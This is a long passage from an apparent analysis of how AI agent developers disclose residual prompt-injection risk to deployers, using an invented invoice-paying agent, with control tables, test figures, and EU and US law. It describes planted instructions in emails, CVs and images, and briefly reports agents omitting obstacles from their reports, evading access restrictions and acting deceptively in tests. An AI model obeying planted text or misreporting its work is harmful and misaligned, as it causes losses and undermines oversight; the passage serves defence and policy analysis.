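*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) makes the same assumption about agents that manage computer clusters. Its example policy lets an agent resize a running service but not shrink it to zero or delete it. The cluster itself enforces the policy, so the policy holds even if someone steals the agent's credentials and bypasses the agent's software. This is a reason to set the invoice agent's cap at the bank. The paper reports no measurements, so it supports the design of such controls but doesn't show how much they reduce losses.

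Every control also needs someone to run it. Goli (2026), in *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer About Every AI Agent*, asks for named owners and points out that a written policy of minimal access doesn't prove that the agent had minimal access when something went wrong. The table therefore includes a check for each control. A developer can supply the first two columns and suggest entries for the others, and the deployer can replace the job titles with names.

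| Remaining risk | Control | Owner | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent email triggers a payment | Spending limit: one payment per email, at most €5,000 | Finance director | Try to pay €5,001 each month |
| Supplier's bank details are false | Approval: a person phones the supplier | Accounts manager | Compare changed details with call records |
| Agent reveals another supplier's prices | Narrower permissions: one supplier's records at a time, and no sending of replies | IT administrator | Ask the agent to open a different supplier's file |
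| Agent pays an invoice twice | Payment software blocks a second payment for the same order | Accounts manager | Resubmit a paid test invoice |
| Planted text stays in memory (untested) | Clear memory after each email | IT administrator | Inspect the memory after a test email |
| A wrong payment goes unnoticed | Logging: a record outside the agent, compared with bank statements every week | Internal auditor | Trace ten payments back to their orders |

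Approvals work best when they are rare. A clerk who has to approve 200 payments a day will soon stop reading them, so the example asks for a phone call only when bank details are new.

The log has to come from the payment software because an agent's own account may be incomplete. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI found its GPT-6.2 models more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. David C suggests also logging failed tool calls, since attackers usually need several tries and the failures may give early warning.

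David C also endorses a stricter rule, from a discussion between Willison and another developer, that a model processing text from some party should have only that party's privileges. Suppliers may send invoices but can't make the company pay them, so the invented agent breaks this rule. To comply, the deployer could have the agent only extract the order number, amount and bank account. Conventional software would then compare these with the company's records and pay if they matched. That design is safer, and a deployer with tidy purchase orders should prefer it. A company whose invoices often differ from its orders would have to send many invoices to staff, which removes much of the reason for buying the agent. David C thinks a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a bad use for a language model.

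OpenAI advises users of its Atlas browser to leave the agent logged out of websites unless the task requires an account, check what an action would do before confirming it, and avoid broad instructions such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed". These precautions need no new software. A narrower instruction for the invoice agent could be "pay invoices that match an open purchase order". OpenAI notes that narrow instructions make attacks harder but don't eliminate the risk.

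Some products already include controls of this kind. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) lists custom rules that users can set and a separate check before a dot acts. A disclosure should say which controls are already on, so that the deployer doesn't assume a protection is active when the deployer still has to configure it.

The incident contact in part 8 matters because a deployer may not discover a failure on its own. Goli contrasts two cases from 2026. The UK AI Security Institute noticed unusual data leaving a test system and contained the incident within an hour. An OpenAI agent got around access restrictions on an Australian government portal on June 18, but the affected agency, Services Australia, was not notified until September 10, 84 days later. If the developer promises to notify within 24 hours, the deployer can hold it to that deadline.

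### How much one control buys

Developers often recommend controls without measuring how well they work, but OpenAI tested a confirmation policy in its simulated workplaces. The table gives the share of relevant cases that ended badly.

| Model | Unauthorised transactions, without policy | With policy | Data exfiltration, without policy | With policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.5% | 5.3% | 15.4% | 8.5% |
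| GPT-5.6 Terra | 24.6% | 4.6% | 9.6% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.0% | 7.4% | 14.1% | 8.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.8% | 4.3% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

For Astra, the policy cut unauthorised transactions by more than a third but left data exfiltration about the same. An agent can easily recognise a payment as something to ask about, but a leak may happen inside an ordinary step, such as attaching the wrong file, where the agent sees no reason to ask. This may be why the invoice agent's deployer would need to restrict the agent's access to records as well as require approvals.

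The confirmation policy helped the older models far more, cutting their unauthorised transactions by about four fifths. With the policy, the older Terra had a lower rate of unauthorised transactions (4.6%) than Astra had without it (6.8%). A deployer worried about payments might therefore gain more from adding a confirmation policy than from buying the newer model, though Astra without the policy still leaked less than Luna or Sol did with it.

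OpenAI gives neither sample sizes nor confidence intervals for these rates. If the rates came from separate sets of cases, each set would need roughly 650 cases for the difference between 6.8% and 4.3% to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The change in Astra's leaks is probably noise. The tasks had no attacker, so the results show how well the policy prevents mistakes, not how well it stops fraud. The policy is also only an instruction, which makes it a weaker protection than a payment system that requires a person's approval.

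Shorter sessions may also help. OpenAI gave dots a series of related tasks with changing permissions. It flagged moderate overreach, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, in 8.6% of samples with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% of samples with ten. Starting a new session for each supplier is therefore a sensible precaution for the invoice agent, although nobody has measured its effect there.

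A control can block ordinary work as well as disallowed actions, and a developer can measure how often it does each. OpenAI tested a second model that reviews a dot's actions before they run. The test used 30 disallowed actions in each of six categories to see how many the reviewer caught, and 5,000 real requests from employees to see how often it blocked ordinary work. A deployer needs both figures to judge whether the protection is worth the interruptions.

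### Choosing words that readers take as intended

A developer may write "a successful attack is unlikely" and mean 1%. When Lichtenstein and Newman (1967) asked people to put numbers on common phrases, "unlikely" averaged about 18%, with answers from near zero to almost 50%. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's official definition is also vague, covering any probability up to 33%.

A disclosure that uses a word like "unlikely" should give the number in the same sentence, because defining the word in a glossary isn't enough. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), Budescu, Por and colleagues gave volunteers in 24 countries sentences from IPCC reports. The readers generally took the probability phrases to mean something closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the numerical range beside each phrase brought their answers closer to the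 intended meaning.

Vague words can also make a product look riskier than it is. Knapp, Raynor and Berry (2004) told patients taking a cholesterol drug about a side effect that occurs in 0.04% of cases. Patients who read that it was "rare" put their risk at 18% on average, while those who read the figure put it at 2.1%, which was still too high but much closer.

The format of a number also affects decisions. Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000) asked clinicians whether to discharge a psychiatric patient. When told that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would commit a violent act, 41% refused, compared with 21% of those told that similar patients had a 20% chance of doing so. Frequencies seem to make people picture the cases. A developer could exploit this by giving failures as percentages and successes as counts. A disclosure should therefore use the same format for both, preferably a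 count with its percentage.

The denominator should stay the same too. Yamagishi (1997) found that people rated a cancer that kills 1,286 people out of 10,000 as riskier than one that kills 24.14 out of 100, although the second is almost twice as deadly. A disclosure that gives one threat as "3 in 1,000" and another as "1 in 100" could lead deployers to make the same mistake.

Readers also need to know what a percentage refers to. Gigerenzer and colleagues (2005) asked people in five cities what a 30% chance of rain tomorrow meant. New York was the only city where most people chose the meteorologists' meaning, that it rains on 30% of days with such a forecast. Many people in the other cities thought it would rain for 30% of the time or over 30% of the area. "A 1% risk" for the invoice agent could similarly mean 1% of emails, days or customers, so the example specifies comparable emails.

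A well-worded disclosure doesn't help if nobody reads it. In Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch's *The biggest lie on the Internet*, 543 students signed up for a fictitious social network whose terms required them to hand over their first-born child, and about 98% missed the clause. Warnings that interrupt people can do better, depending on their design. Akhawe and Felt analysed more than 25 million browser warnings in *Alice in Warningland* (2013) and found that users clicked past 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections but only a third of Firefox's.

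Whatever its legal effect, a warning prevents a loss only if someone acts on it. Rather than rely on part 6 alone, the invoice agent's developer would do better to ship the agent with the €5,000 cap already set and show the possible yearly loss when someone tries to raise the cap.

The people in these studies were patients, clinicians, students and ordinary web users. Procurement staff may read more carefully, though they also have more documents to read. A developer can quickly test a draft by giving it to five or six intended readers and asking them how much they could lose, what the agent must not do and what they would set up first. If their answers differ, the draft needs revision.

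### How much detail to publish

A list of untested threats helps attackers as well as deployers. The categories are public, but the list would show a fraudster which ones this developer skipped, and so where to start. That would help someone who can send only a few emails before the company becomes suspicious.

The deployer still gains more from the list than an attacker does. An attacker can easily find the gap by testing a few scanned invoices, whereas a deployer may never notice it. Disclosing a known weakness with a reliable exploit can help attackers more. In that case, the deployer needs to know the route, the possible harm and the control, but not the wording of the attack.

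OpenAI's public safeguards section for dots summarises an internal report that contains further details, including information that attackers might use. OpenAI's leadership relied on the internal report when it decided that the safeguards were sufficient, so customers see less evidence than the people who approved the launch. A public summary reaches every deployer, including those too small to negotiate, but readers can't tell whether the developer left something out to protect them or itself.

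A confidential report can include results for each scenario and enough detail to reproduce a weakness. It suits a bank that has security staff and a contract with the developer. It is less suitable for a product with thousands of customers, because an attacker could become one of them. Confidentiality also prevents deployers from sharing findings with each other and outside researchers from checking the developer's claims.

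Delaying publication of a finding gives the developer time to fix the problem first. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) is an example from biological safety. On October 30, SecureBio gave OpenAI preliminary findings, including that an early variant, tested with system-level classifiers off, rarely refused requests for help with evading screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused them all. SecureBio delivered its final report on November 13, OpenAI released the model on November 17, and a public summary followed on December 2. The delay did little harm, because OpenAI had corrected the behaviour and every variant with production safeguards had always refused such requests.

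Delaying disclosure is harder to justify when deployers are already using the agent. Software companies and security researchers often agree to wait about 90 days for a patch, but a developer may never completely fix an agent's weakness to injection. The delay needs an end date, because waiting for a complete fix could mean never publishing. During the delay, the developer can tell deployers what to do without giving the reason, for example "turn off replies to new senders until 15 January". Agreeing on the terms before testing starts reduces arguments later. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, about a November 2026 pilot with four outside organisations, lists publication and responsible disclosure periods among its protocols.

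For the invoice agent, a reasonable division would be:

| Information | Who gets it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Untested threats, by category | Everyone | At once |
| Counts, confidence limits and test conditions | Everyone | At once |
| Route, harm and control for each open weakness | Every deployer, with an outline for the public | At once |
| Results for each scenario | Deployers that accept confidentiality | On request |
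| Wording of attacks that worked | Developer and assessor, then the public | After a fix, or after 90 days if the controls in part 6 block the attack |

If the developer finds an untested route that is easy to exploit and that deployers cannot block, it should disable the route before publishing the list. Leaving the route open and omitting it from the list would do more to protect the developer's reputation than to protect deployers.

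### Bad sentences and corrected versions

All of these sentences are invented and concern the invoice agent.

| Bad sentence | What is wrong | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| "Payables Agent has been hardened against prompt injection." | It gives no attacker, test or result | "An automated attacker that we had not used in training sent 300 fraudulent emails. None led to a wrong payment, but up to about 1 in 100 such emails might." |
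| "The agent blocked 100% of attacks." | It presents a sample as a guarantee | "The agent resisted all 300 attacks in our test. We did not test scanned invoices or attacks spread over several emails." |
| "Data leakage is unlikely." | Readers will supply their own number | "In 6 of 100 scenarios (6%), an email got the agent to reveal another supplier's prices." |
| "Your expected loss is €2,500 a year." | It turns an upper limit into a forecast and hides the assumptions | "If you receive 50 comparable attacks a year and limit each to one payment of €5,000, our test allows an expected loss of up to €2,500 a year. You could lose more in a bad year." |
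| "Customers should maintain appropriate human oversight." | Nobody knows what to do | "Before accepting new bank details, have your accounts manager phone the supplier on a number you already hold." |
| "Confirmation prompts protect against unauthorised actions." | It extends one result to every kind of harm | "In our test, confirmation prompts reduced wrong payments but not leaks. Restrict the agent's access to supplier records as well." |
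| "Certain attack types were out of scope." | The deployer can't tell which risks remain | "We did not test scanned invoices. Send them to a person." |
| "Results are accurate as of the date of publication." | It gives neither the test date nor an expiry date | "We tested version 3.2.1 from 2 to 13 November 2026. The result lapses on 13 May 2027, or earlier if anyone changes the configuration." |

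## What the law requires deployers to be told

The disclosure for Payables Agent includes a statement that nobody tested scanned invoices. In December 2026, a developer could usually have left that statement out without breaking a disclosure law. None of the main EU and US rules expressly mentions untested attacks. Several have wording that might cover them, but most of those rules have not taken effect or apply to only a few kinds of agent.

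| Law | Applies from | Who gets the information | Wording closest to a duty to mention an untested attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | Deployers of high-risk systems | Circumstances that may affect the expected cybersecurity |
| EU AI Act, Article 25 | Same dates | Companies that create a high-risk system from someone else's product | "Known limitations and failure modes" |
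| EU AI Act, Article 53 | 2 August 2025 | Companies that build a model into their own system | The model's "capabilities and limitations" |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, user information | 11 December 2027 | Users of software and connected devices | Circumstances that may lead to significant cybersecurity risks |
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | The public | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments |
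| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | The public | The same summaries |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit delays it | Deployers and consumers | The system's constraints |
| US Federal Trade Commission Act | Already in force | Anyone the claim is aimed at | Omissions that make a claim misleading |

### Deployers and downstream providers

Under the AI Act, a deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. A company that sells an agent under its own name is a provider, even if another company trained the agent's model. According to the definition reproduced by Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, a "downstream provider" is the provider of an AI system that integrates an AI model, whoever made the model.

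The law firm is a deployer if it subscribes to a finished browser agent. If it builds its own agent on a model accessed through an API, it becomes a downstream provider, even if only its own staff use the agent. The Act requires model developers to give documentation to downstream providers, but not to firms that only use a finished product.

Deployers get most of their rights to information only if the system is high-risk, for example because it screens job applicants or assesses people's credit. The European Commission explains in an FAQ that agents are not a separate category and that the existing rules for systems and models apply to them. Payables Agent would not normally be high-risk, and neither would the law firm's agent, since the Act's entry on justice covers systems used by or for courts. Deployers of agents that are not high-risk have no right under the Act to security test results.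 When the Commission proposed the Act, it estimated that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements.

A hiring agent that reads CVs would be high-risk, and it is an easy target for indirect injection because an applicant's CV can contain a hidden instruction to rank them first.

### Residual risk and instructions for high-risk agents

*Article 9*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires the provider of a high-risk system to reduce risks until the residual risk from each hazard, and from the system overall, "is judged to be acceptable". The provider makes that judgement. It must reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, add controls for those it can't eliminate, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. It must also test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance, so it can't set the thresholds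 after seeing the results.

The Act doesn't define "acceptable". *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* proposes interpreting it using an established principle of safety regulation, that risks should be as low as reasonably practicable. On that reading, a provider that skipped an easy and obvious test would struggle to justify calling the remaining risk acceptable.

Article 9 does not itself require the provider to tell deployers how much risk remains. The Commission's 2021 proposal required residual risks to be "communicated to the user", but legislators removed that requirement, so deployers have to rely on Article 13. Article 9 also covers only risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. An injection that made the hiring agent reject applicants unfairly could count, but one that only cost the employer money probably would not.

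According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the instructions for use must include the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity "against which the high-risk AI system has been tested and validated", and "any known and foreseeable circumstances" that may affect that level. The information must also be "concise, complete, correct and clear".

Suppose the hiring agent's developer tested the agent against planted text in typed CVs but not in scanned ones. A deployer could argue that scanned CVs are a foreseeable circumstance, so instructions that give a level of cybersecurity without mentioning them are incomplete. The developer could reply that the provision covers only what it tested, and that "known and foreseeable" excludes an effect nobody has measured. That reply fails if the attack could lead to discrimination, because another item in the same list covers any "known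 *or* foreseeable" circumstance that may lead to risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer seems to have the better argument, but no court has had to decide, because the duty does not apply yet.

Even then, the developer may have to disclose only that scanned CVs can carry attacks, not that it never tested scanned CVs. It also has a reason not to disclose this, because Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts to exploit their vulnerabilities. A developer that admits it did not test for an obvious attack may be supplying evidence that it broke that rule.

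### What the EU postponed

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The EU postponed them in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force six days before that date, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

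The delay was partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then, and it covers quality management. Providers therefore have no official standard for testing an agent's cybersecurity or reporting the result.

High-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. A developer that retrains its agent every month against new attacks can't easily tell when the design has changed enough to end the exemption. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) notes that the Commission's AI Office was preparing guidelines on a closely related question, what counts as a substantial modification.

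### What model developers owe those who build on their models

*Article 53* of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give downstream providers enough information to have "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and to meet their own obligations under the Act. These duties already apply, and the European Commission has had power to enforce them since August 2026. Developers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Some open-source models are exempt, but not those that the Act classes as posing systemic risk, meaning potential for large-scale harm.

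The minimum information that a model's developer must give companies building on it is listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XII*. It includes the model's intended tasks, acceptable-use policies, release date, architecture, input formats and licence, and information on training and testing data. The list doesn't include security test results. For models with systemic risk, a separate annex requires evaluation results and a description of any adversarial testing, but developers give that documentation to regulators on request. A company building an agent on the model may therefore not learn which attacks the developer tried, even though the AI Office can.

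It is unclear whether an untested attack is a "limitation" of the model. A developer could argue that a gap in testing limits only what it knows about the model, and that Annex XII doesn't require it to disclose such gaps. But from December 2027, a company building the hiring agent will have to state a tested level of cybersecurity, and Article 53 entitles it to the information it needs to comply. Developers can protect trade secrets, but disclosing that they did not test attacks through images is unlikely to reveal one.

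The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta declined. Signatories fill in a standard documentation form and publish a contact for requests. If a downstream provider requests further information that it needs to understand the model or comply with the Act, the signatory normally has 14 days to supply it. The form has no field for untested attacks, but a downstream provider can ask about them and explain why it needs the answer.

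The Code's safety and security chapter covers risks from autonomy and tool use, but signatories send their full reports to the AI Office. They publish summaries only if needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and a fraudulent invoice would be far too small to count as one.

### Duties between suppliers

A company that buys a general-purpose agent and uses it to sort job applications has changed the agent's purpose to a high-risk one, so it becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page lists what the original provider must then give the company, including technical documentation, access for testing, and information about "known limitations and failure modes". An attack that nobody tried can't be a known failure mode, but a developer that knows its tests left out images arguably knows of a limitation.

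The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. Developers of general-purpose agents have an incentive to include that restriction in their terms. A deployer that ignores it would have to meet all the provider's obligations without the original provider's help.

Article 25 also requires a high-risk system's provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on what information the suppliers will share. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, notes that the Act does not specify what this information must include, only that it must reflect the state of the art and enable the provider to comply. The flexibility is useful, but suppliers that consider the demands uncertain or excessive may refuse to serve high-risk uses. Schnurr also doubts that the rule can work smoothly for agents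 that call outside services while running. For example, a search engine's operator may not know that a hiring agent is using the engine, let alone have signed an agreement with the agent's provider.

The reference to the state of the art is probably the most useful part for untested attacks. In its guidance, OWASP already tells assessors to report gaps in coverage as findings, so a provider can reasonably ask its model supplier for a list of those gaps. The AI Office may publish voluntary model contract terms, and a clause on untested threats would fit naturally among them.

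### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices whether or not they use high-risk AI, so it applies to many agents that are not subject to the AI Act's stricter duties. It clearly covers a browser that users install, such as Atlas. An agent available only as an online service is generally not covered, unless it provides a function that another product needs in order to work.

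From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must tell users about any known or foreseeable circumstance that may lead to significant cybersecurity risks during intended use or foreseeable misuse. This requirement is the best argument in EU law for disclosing the risk from an untested attack. Instructions hidden in images are a well-known technique, so a manufacturer would find it hard to call them unforeseeable. However, it could warn deployers that "text in images may manipulate the agent" without telling them that it had never tested such attacks.

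The same law will require products to reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities. No regulator or court has settled how that applies to an agent whose developer accepts that some injections will always work. If this general susceptibility counted as a known exploitable vulnerability, no such agent could be sold, so regulators will probably apply the rule to specific weaknesses, such as an injection known to work on a particular version.

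Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents to the authorities and inform affected users. An attack that the manufacturer never tested triggers these duties only after someone has used it.

### California, New York and Colorado

California's SB 53 covers developers of frontier models, which it defines as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or substantially modifies an existing one. New York's RAISE Act will require the same report from 1 January 2027, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* lists the report's contents, which include the release date, supported languages, intended uses and a way to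 contact the developer. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

Deployers can read these public reports, but they are a poor source on prompt injection. Both states define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An email that makes an agent leak a law firm's client files does far less harm than that. Even for catastrophic risks, the developer summarises the assessments it carried out and has no express duty to list those it did not carry out. California does prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer that claimed to have tested every route to such harm would need to have done so.

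Colorado's law targets deployers more directly. The state replaced its broad 2024 AI law before it took effect. The new law, SB 26-189, covers automated tools that materially influence "consequential decisions" about consumers (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). It will apply to decisions made from 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it.

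Colorado's new law requires developers and deployers to document and communicate the system's constraints and the categories of data used in training, according to Mondaq's *Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act*. For a hiring agent, a known weakness to text hidden in CVs would plausibly be a constraint, but it is less clear whether an untested attack would be. The attorney general's rules could settle this. Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act* notes that the attorney general must adopt rules clarifying the disclosure requirements by the day the law takes effect. Payables Agent does not make hiring or similar decisions about consumers, so its developer would have no duty under this law.

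### When "secure" or "hardened" is deceptive

A developer with no duty to disclose can still break the law through its advertising. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, can act against deceptive claims under Section 5 of the FTC Act. The FTC's 1983 policy statement defines deception as a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably, on a point that matters to their decisions. A company also needs a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it.

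Business customers can benefit from this law too. In 2016, Henry Schein Practice Solutions paid $250,000 to settle FTC charges over software for dental practices. According to the FTC, the company advertised industry-standard encryption but used a weaker method of protecting patients' data.

"Hardened" is a risky word because some buyers will take it to mean that attacks no longer work, which is not true of any current agent. Under the FTC's policy, if reasonable customers understand a claim in more than one way and one of those meanings is false, the seller is liable for the misleading one.

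Lawyers disagree more about "secure". Courts often dismiss vague praise as puffery, or boasting that no reasonable buyer relies on. In a securities case against the software company SolarWinds, a federal judge in 2024 dismissed claims based on general statements about the company's commitment to security, but allowed claims based on its published description of access controls and password practices. The Securities and Exchange Commission dropped the case in 2025, and the ruling concerned investors, so it is only a guide to how the FTC Act would apply. It suggests that "security is our priority" is fairly safe to say, but that "secure against prompt injection" is a factual claim that needs evidence.

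A true test result can also mislead. Workado advertised 98% accuracy for its tool for detecting AI-written text, but in a 2025 case the FTC alleged that the company had developed the tool on academic writing and that it was only 53% accurate on general text. Similarly, a developer that advertises "blocked 100% of attacks" after testing only typed emails may be misleading customers whose agents also read scans, unless it discloses that it did not test scans.

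Complete silence about a risk can be unfair even when it is not deceptive. In *International Harvester* (1984), the FTC considered a company that had not properly warned farmers that hot fuel could spray from its tractors. It found no deception, because the lack of a warning did not make any of the company's claims misleading. It still found the practice unfair, because the hazard could cause serious injury, users could not reasonably avoid it, and a warning would have cost little.

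A deployer could make the same argument about a dangerous weakness that the developer knew about. It is weaker for an attack that nobody has tested, because the FTC would have to show that the silence caused or was likely to cause substantial injury. For a developer that makes no security claims at all, there may be no US rule that requires it to mention the gap. (Duties to warn under product-liability law are a separate matter.)

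EU rules on misleading advertising protect businesses as well as consumers, but national law determines most of the remedies. Because these rules apply to advertising, they give a deployer little help against a developer that says nothing.

### The FTC's inquiry

The FTC is now examining AI developers' safety practices and marketing together. On October 14, 2026, it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands of more than 50 pages each, covering security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). The agency can use these documents to compare what the companies told customers with what their own records show. Twelve days later, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

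An investigative demand is not a finding that a company broke the law. The inquiry follows incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites or acted deceptively in tests, so it may never address what developers tell deployers about prompt injection. A federal task force co-chaired by the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, has also announced that AI companies must immediately notify and remediate when incidents occur, but this mandate does not cover attacks that no one has tried.

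Most of the law in force in December 2026 applies to what developers say, not what they leave out, so a deployer should ask for a written list of the classes of attack that the developer did not test. A developer that answers "none" without having tested attacks through scanned documents has made a specific false statement, which it could not easily defend as puffery.

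## Who bears the loss when a hardened agent fails

Suppose a wholesaler uses Payables Agent, the invented invoice agent, which its developer built on a larger company's model. A fraudster poses as one of the wholesaler's suppliers and emails an invoice with hidden instructions. The agent pays €40,000 into the fraudster's account. It also replies with a spreadsheet from the mailbox that contains the bank details of 300 customers awaiting refunds. In its disclosure, the developer had told the wholesaler to cap payments at €5,000, phone suppliers about new bank details and have a person send the agent's replies, but the wholesaler did none of this.

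The fraudster empties the account before anyone notices. The real supplier still wants its €40,000, and the customers want compensation. The wholesaler will probably have to pay them all and has few ways to get the money back.

### Claims against the wholesaler

The wholesaler's bank will usually treat the payment as authorised, because the agent used the wholesaler's own credentials. The bank that received the money is also hard to sue. In *Studco v. 1st Advantage* (2025), a US manufacturer sent about $559,000 to an account in someone else's name after a fraudster emailed it new bank details. A federal appeals court ruled that the receiving credit union did not have to repay the money, because it had no actual knowledge of the name mismatch.

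The supplier can probably insist on a second payment. In *Thomas v. Corbyn Restaurant Development* (2025), the defendants had wired a $475,000 settlement to someone posing as the other side's lawyer. A California appeals court held that they had to bear the loss because they had been in the best position to prevent the fraud. A wholesaler that could have phoned its supplier is in much the same position, although the supplier might have to share the loss if the fraudster had broken into the supplier's mailbox.

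In the EU, the 300 customers can claim compensation under the data protection regulation (GDPR). The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that an organisation doesn't escape liability merely because criminals caused the leak. The organisation has to prove it was not responsible, and a customer's fear that their data will be misused can count as damage. Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested in 2024 that about €100 might be appropriate for simply losing control of personal data. At that rate the wholesaler would owe €30,000 if every customer claimed, nearly as much as the fraudster took.

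Blaming the agent won't protect a company from liability. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong fare information its chatbot gave a passenger, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. Since January 2026, California has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the system caused the harm autonomously.

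A company whose hijacked agent harms others may also be liable for negligence. In *Thought for the week*, an October 2026 opinion piece, the data-security lawyer Hengesbaugh expects the outcome to depend on contractual limits and indemnities and on whether the harm was foreseeable. The wholesaler would struggle to call this harm unforeseeable, because the developer's disclosure had described it.

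### What the suppliers' contracts cover

The wholesaler has a contract with the agent's developer, who has a separate contract with the model supplier. Both contracts are likely to resemble the large suppliers' standard terms. The clauses that matter most are warranties (promises about the product), liability caps, and indemnities, in which one party agrees to cover claims that outsiders bring against the other.

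| Supplier | Who answers for what an agent does | What the supplier's indemnity covers | Liability cap | Pre-release products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Customer | Intellectual property claims | 12 months' fees, with exceptions | No liability |
| Anthropic | Customer, for all activity under its account | Intellectual property claims | 12 months' fees | $1,000 or 12 months' fees, whichever is less |
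| Microsoft | Customer, for agents it creates | Intellectual property claims, on conditions | Depends on the customer's licensing agreement | Depends on the product |
| Google Cloud | Depends on the agreement | Copyright claims over AI output | Depends on the agreement | $25,000 or the agreement's cap, whichever is less |

Neither OpenAI's service terms nor Anthropic's commercial terms mention prompt injection, so general clauses decide who pays. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make users of dots and similar features "responsible for actions they take and content they share on your behalf". Users must also set limits, review what the agent does and answer for its transactions. A customer could argue that a payment ordered by a fraudster was not made on the customer's behalf. But that argument would be weak for a wholesaler that let the agent pay and reply unsupervised, because the same clause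 requires the customer to supervise the agent.

Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the customer gets the service "as is". The terms cap liability, even for negligence and strict product liability, and exclude indirect losses such as lost profits and lost data. If the wholesaler paid €300 a month on similar terms, it could recover at most a year's fees, €3,600, of the €40,000 stolen from it. It would first have to show that the developer broke the contract or was negligent, and that the stolen money was a direct loss.

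OpenAI's business agreement is slightly more generous. The May 2025 version warrants that the services will materially match their documentation, and its liability cap does not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. (The version dated January 1, 2026 kept those exceptions, according to *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026) from ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms.) A warranty like this gives a developer a reason to disclose residual risk. If the documentation states that the agent blocks planted instructions, a single malicious email that gets through may breach the warranty. That email would be consistent with documentation stating that up to 1 in 100 such attacks succeed.

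The indemnities can make the deployer's position worse. Anthropic's customers must defend it against outsiders' claims related to their "inputs", which include anything they submit to the model. A fraudster's email reaches the model as an input. If the 300 customers sued Anthropic, it could argue that the deployer had to pay for the defence and any judgment. The cap does not limit that obligation. OpenAI's agreement has a similar clause covering claims about applications that customers build. ConductAtlas reports that in October 2026 Google Cloud extended its customers' duty to indemnify it to cover breaches involving AI agents.

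Pre-release products, which include many new agent features, come with even less protection. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* limit its liability for them to $1,000, while Google Cloud offers no indemnity and limits its liability to $25,000. A deployer that lets a beta agent make payments therefore takes on nearly all of the risk.

Suppliers could cover losses from prompt injection, possibly in the way they already cover copyright claims. Microsoft will defend customers against copyright claims over AI output if they haven't disabled its content filters and have put the required protections in place. An injection indemnity could work the same way, with the supplier paying up to a fixed amount if the deployer had left every safeguard on and put the listed controls in place. Suppliers may resist because an attacker can hit thousands of customers at once with one new technique, which makes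 the total loss hard to predict.

### When a cap does not hold

Courts don't always enforce liability caps. California law governs Anthropic's terms for most customers outside Europe, and in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025) the state's supreme court ruled that a contract can't limit damages for wilful injury. Companies can still limit liability for an ordinary breach of contract. A developer that knew its agent's payment filter had failed but told customers it worked could therefore lose the protection of its cap, while a developer that merely missed an attack probably would not.

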